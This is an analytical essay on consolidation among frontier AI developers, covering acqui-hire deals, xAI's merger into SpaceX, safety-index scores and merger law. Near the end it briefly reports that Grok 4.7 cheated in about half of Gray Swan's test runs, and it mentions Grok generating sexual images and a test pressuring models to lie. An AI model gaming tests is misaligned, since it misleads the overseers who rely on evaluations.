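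Forethought thinks that how AI projects are organized matters more than how many there are. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models close to its best. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second option would keep more of today's variety of owners and would limit the race as long as the central body could refuse any of the companies.

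## Does consolidation remove useful variety?

Companies have been consolidating on their own, although no government has merged the leading Western developers. Large companies buy start-ups, hire their staff, take shares in them and rent them computing power. Some of these deals remove a developer altogether, while others leave it less independent.

### Is the number of developers falling?

Money for training the most capable models is highly concentrated. According to Radical Ventures, the established frontier developers have raised about ten times as much as all the new researcher-led labs combined. Revenue is also uneven. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at $20 billion, at least a hundred times Z.ai's annualized revenue in the first half of 2025.

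Ownership of computing power is concentrated, as is its use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about three-fifths of the world's rented cloud computing, and most developers without their own data centres depend on at least one of them. SpaceX now rents out computing power on a large scale too. At the monthly prices 杨 reports, Anthropic and Google together pay it about 26 billion dollars a year.

It is less clear that the number of frontier developers is falling. S&P Global followed 14 leading generative AI start-ups from early 2024 and found two years later that nine had stalled and newer companies had overtaken them. Of the ten that had raised the most money by 2024, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a larger company or greatly declined. At that rate of loss, about 16 per cent a year, half of the ten would be gone within four years.

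But newcomers have filled many of the gaps, so the size of the leading group has been fairly steady even though its members change quickly. S&P Global counts 239 start-ups of the generative AI era worth at least a billion dollars each. It names xAI among the newcomers that had overtaken the early leaders, although SpaceX had bought xAI three weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in summer 2026, one more than in winter, and kept DeepSeek on the list even though no DeepSeek model ranked in the top ten that April.

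### How developers lose their independence

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid a reported 650 million dollars, mostly for a licence to its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August for a reported 2.7 billion dollars. All three start-ups survived as legal entities, so counting registered companies would miss this consolidation.

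Inflection was a public benefit corporation, with a duty to weigh a public purpose. Most of the people who had built its models moved to a listed company without that duty, while Inflection kept the duty and turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Inflection was also one of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, two months after it lost most of the staff it would have needed to train a frontier model. A deal like this separates a developer's commitments from its capabilities, so someone who counts only charters and signed pledges will miss the change.

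Adept said that building its own general models would have meant spending much of its time raising money. Character.AI kept most of its staff after its deal with Google but planned to rely more on other companies' models. Families have sued over deaths and self-harm among Character.AI's users. Because of the deal, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted those lawsuits against Google DeepMind, even though Character.AI still ran the product. In December 2025 the institute advised Google DeepMind to consider distancing itself from the start-up.

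Minority stakes and cloud contracts change a developer less than an acquisition does. Anthropic kept its staff, its policies and its Long-Term Benefit Trust after Amazon and Google bought shares. The risk comes from what a developer owes its suppliers. S&P Global describes "circular" deals, in which a technology company invests in a start-up that spends the money on the investor's own cloud services. It also reports that developers increasingly borrow against their chips. A developer with loans to repay cannot easily leave those chips idle while it investigates a dangerous model, even if its charter allows it to.

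Such debts could also bring down several developers together. S&P Global estimates that OpenAI has committed to spend more than a trillion dollars on infrastructure over ten years, and points out that its annual revenue is only 2 per cent of that. Spread evenly, the spending comes to about 100 billion dollars a year, and revenue of 20 billion would cover a fifth of it. If investors stopped covering the shortfall for one developer, they might well stop for others, regardless of who owned or controlled them.

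When a developer closes, its published policies no longer bind anyone and its safety staff have to find other work. Its creditors have a claim on its computers but no reason to continue its safety research. Whether anything useful survives depends on what the developer had published and who hires its staff.

Smaller national companies sometimes pool their efforts instead. South Korea has a programme worth 530 billion won (390 million dollars) to support Korean language models. In 2025 the government chose five teams, most of them groups of companies and universities, and planned to cut them in stages to two. A joint venture adds a developer if none of the partners could have trained a large model alone, but reduces the number of developers if several could have. Officials also select the teams, and the programme's main aim is a competitive Korean model, so better safety practices give a team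 no particular advantage.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both, so the merger reduced the number of separate companies but not the number of independent decision-makers. It also didn't remove an unusual legal form, because xAI no longer had one.

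Its score on the safety index fell from 1.17 in the winter edition to 0.65 in the summer edition, but the dates make it harder to blame the merger for the drop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | xAI dismisses Devin Kim, an engineer who says he had raised safety concerns |
| 8 November 2025 | Evidence for the score of 1.17 ends |
| Late 2025 | Users flood X with sexual images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok |
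| 30 December 2025 | xAI updates its safety framework, with two numerical limits |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| 10 February 2026 | Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announces his departure |
| 3 June 2026 | Evidence for the score of 0.65 ends |
| 30 June 2026 | A new framework drops the numerical limits |

Nearly three of the seven months between the two cutoffs came before the merger, as did some of the worst trouble. In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. No court has tested that claim yet. TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* repeats a former employee's remark to The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, but at least one of The Verge's two sources had left before the February departures.

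The grades also suggest that there is no simple answer. About three-quarters of the fall, recalculated from the published letter grades, came from two of the six areas: governance, where xAI went from a D to an F, and information sharing, where it went from a C to a D. xAI did not answer the summer survey, which probably hurt its grades. But the institute reused xAI's winter answers about whistleblowers, so the missing survey explains less of the governance grade than it might seem to. The sexual images can't explain much of the fall either, at least directly, because xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter edition.

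The other low-scoring companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are a rough comparison because they did not merge. Their scores fell by an average of 0.30, perhaps because the panel and the indicators had changed. A fall of that size would account for more than half of xAI's drop of 0.52. The remaining 0.22 could reflect the merger, the missing survey, the scandal or chance, and it is smaller than the differences among the three Chinese companies.

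The departures are better evidence that the merger did harm. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports that Ba and another co-founder left about a week after the merger, and that four of the original twelve had already left. By mid-March, nine of the eleven co-founders other than Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had quit, been laid off or been dismissed since the acquisition. Nobody has published how many of them worked on safety. Nolan also stresses that the reasons for the February exits were unclear, and that xAI had internal tensions over the pace of product development.

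xAI's published policies changed in both directions. In its December framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test that pressures models to lie. The second limit was remarkably lenient. The first was stricter, though someone who tried 14 different restricted questions would still have had about an even chance of an answer if the model's failures were independent.

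The June framework contains neither number. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with an unquantified margin of safety. The framework also omits an earlier promise to protect employees from retaliation if they anonymously report breaches of it, although California law requires an anonymous channel anyway. But it covers four kinds of risk instead of two, and it commits xAI to a full assessment at least once a year. In December, xAI had relied on its models' basic refusals to prevent hacking, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. In June, it acknowledged that the most advanced models could give attackers meaningful help, and added filters and monitoring.

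The new framework takes its terms from the European code of practice, which EU officials were about to gain the power to enforce. Regulation therefore explains the rewrite at least as well as the merger does. The rewrite also came too late to affect the summer score.

xAI may have stopped a useful practice, which was publishing Grok's standing instructions in full. It began doing this after two unauthorised changes to the instructions in 2025. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic did anything similar. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, xAI had last updated the published instructions in December 2025, before the merger.

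It is also hard to know what would have happened to xAI without the SpaceX merger. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars in debt, little revenue and strong rivals. On its own, xAI would probably have shrunk or closed rather than survived as a cautious, independent developer. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) treats the deal as a way to strengthen a struggling competitor. The merger therefore probably kept a developer in the race, although people usually expect consolidation to reduce the number of competitors.

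### What a larger company might do better

A larger developer can spread the cost of safety work over a bigger budget. A safety team that costs $100 million a year takes 10% of a $1 billion budget but only 1% of a $10 billion budget. But managers still have to choose to hire the team. Four months after xAI became part of a company worth more than $1 trillion, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

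Fewer developers would be easier to oversee. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, so the same coverage would take 72 people for a dozen developers and 24 for four. Few people have the skills for this work, and an evaluator overseeing a dozen companies might do it badly for all of them. This seems the most practical argument for consolidation, and it holds even if no developer is racing.

A company with other businesses also has more to lose from a scandal. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX told prospective investors it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into Grok's images. According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court.

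But a rich parent company can also pay more easily. That sum is 0.2 per cent of xAI's value in the merger and 0.04 per cent of the combined company's value. If SpaceX's other businesses can cover the cost of Grok's failures, its managers may feel less pressure to prevent them than the owners of a small company would.

SpaceX's listing did bring some scrutiny. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group complaining that the company's filing left out Musk's remark about rebuilding xAI. But the group wanted to know whether SpaceX should have reduced the value of xAI in its accounts, not whether Grok is safe. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7, which *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as having safety improvements, but the model cheated in about half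 of Gray Swan's test runs.

### What a merger can destroy

A merger removes an independent trial only if the two developers would have tried different things. Inflection had an unusual legal form and its own models, so its loss looks worse than the loss of a start-up that used the same methods as its buyer. Even so, nobody can point to a safety method that Inflection would have found and Microsoft did not. It is nearly always impossible to see what a lost trial would have found, so the loss is easy to ignore or exaggerate.

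Researchers who object to their employer's methods also need other places to work, and several still exist. Meta and Thinking Machines have hired people who left xAI, according to Wayt, and Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A think tank can criticise a developer but cannot show that a safer way of training a large model works. If only two or three companies had the computers to do that, a researcher who quarrelled with one of them might stay quiet to remain employable at the others. Threats to resign, one of the few forms of pressure that managers have visibly responded to, would also lose force.

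The greatest danger may be that a company becomes too important to restrain. The American government relies on SpaceX to carry astronauts and military satellites. After President Trump and Musk quarrelled in 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly concluded that they could not do without most of them. xAI was an indebted start-up in 2025 but is now part of SpaceX, so an American regulator that wanted to punish it would have to act against a company the government depends on.

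Governments have also approved mergers to improve safety and regretted it. In 2008 British ministers let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing bank, to protect financial stability, despite a warning from the competition authority. The combined bank then needed a very large state rescue. A careful organisation that absorbs a reckless one may take on its problems faster than it can correct them.

### Are specialists growing as generalists concentrate?

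Carroll found that small specialists in brewing and newspapers did better as a few generalists came to dominate, a pattern called resource partitioning. AI investment looks a little like this. S&P Global finds that money is going to a few very large developers and to young companies focused on fields such as law, health care and programming, while companies in the middle struggle. Anysphere, which makes a coding assistant, rose in value from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025.

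The resemblance may be superficial. The theory predicts that specialists will fail less often, and a rise in funding during a boom does not show that. Carroll's generalists also neglected the specialists' customers, whereas OpenAI has made 13 acquisitions, including Torch, a health data start-up. Many AI specialists build their products on the large developers' models, while a microbrewery makes its own beer. More specialists can therefore mean more companies and products without more variety in the underlying models.

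### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities are the only public bodies that routinely decide whether two companies may combine. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. It approved the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The authority also examined Microsoft's partnerships with Mistral and OpenAI, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and found that none of the four qualified for a merger investigation. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

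The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an automatic review. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review the deal anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a different company, that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

In the United States, news organisations reported inquiries into all three hiring deals. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some control rights and access to sensitive information. They also found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers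 to switch suppliers and for rivals to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

None of these decisions or studies treated the loss of a separate approach to safety as a harm. The British authority came closest in 2023, when it included a lasting diversity of business models, both open and closed, in its principles for the AI market, but that principle was meant to give customers a choice.

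The usual measure of concentration would not help an authority that wanted to go further. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of companies' squared market shares, in percentages. The Blau index subtracts the same kind of sum from one, but uses institutional forms instead of companies and fractions instead of percentages. If a company with 20 per cent of a market buys one with 5 per cent, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index rises by 2 × 20 × 5, or 200, whether the smaller company is an ordinary start-up or the last developer with a mission guardian. Under American guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. SpaceX had no share of the market for AI models, so its purchase of xAI did not raise the index.

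Existing law offers two better models. One comes from the 2017 merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The European Commission worried that the merger would leave fewer independent research groups looking for new pesticides, so it made DuPont sell part of its pesticide business and most of its pesticide research organisation. An authority could apply the same reasoning to AI safety research if it had evidence that the merging developers were working on different methods.

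British law on media mergers goes further by letting ministers intervene to keep enough different people in control of newspapers and broadcasters. Parliament decided that a variety of owners was worth protecting even where a merger would not raise prices for readers. A similar rule for AI would let officials ask whether a deal removed the last developer of its kind. They would need to judge which kinds were worth keeping, since a careless developer is not worth saving just because it is unusual.

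Neither model would easily stop a deal like Inflection's, because an authority cannot make researchers stay at a laboratory it has forced a company to sell.
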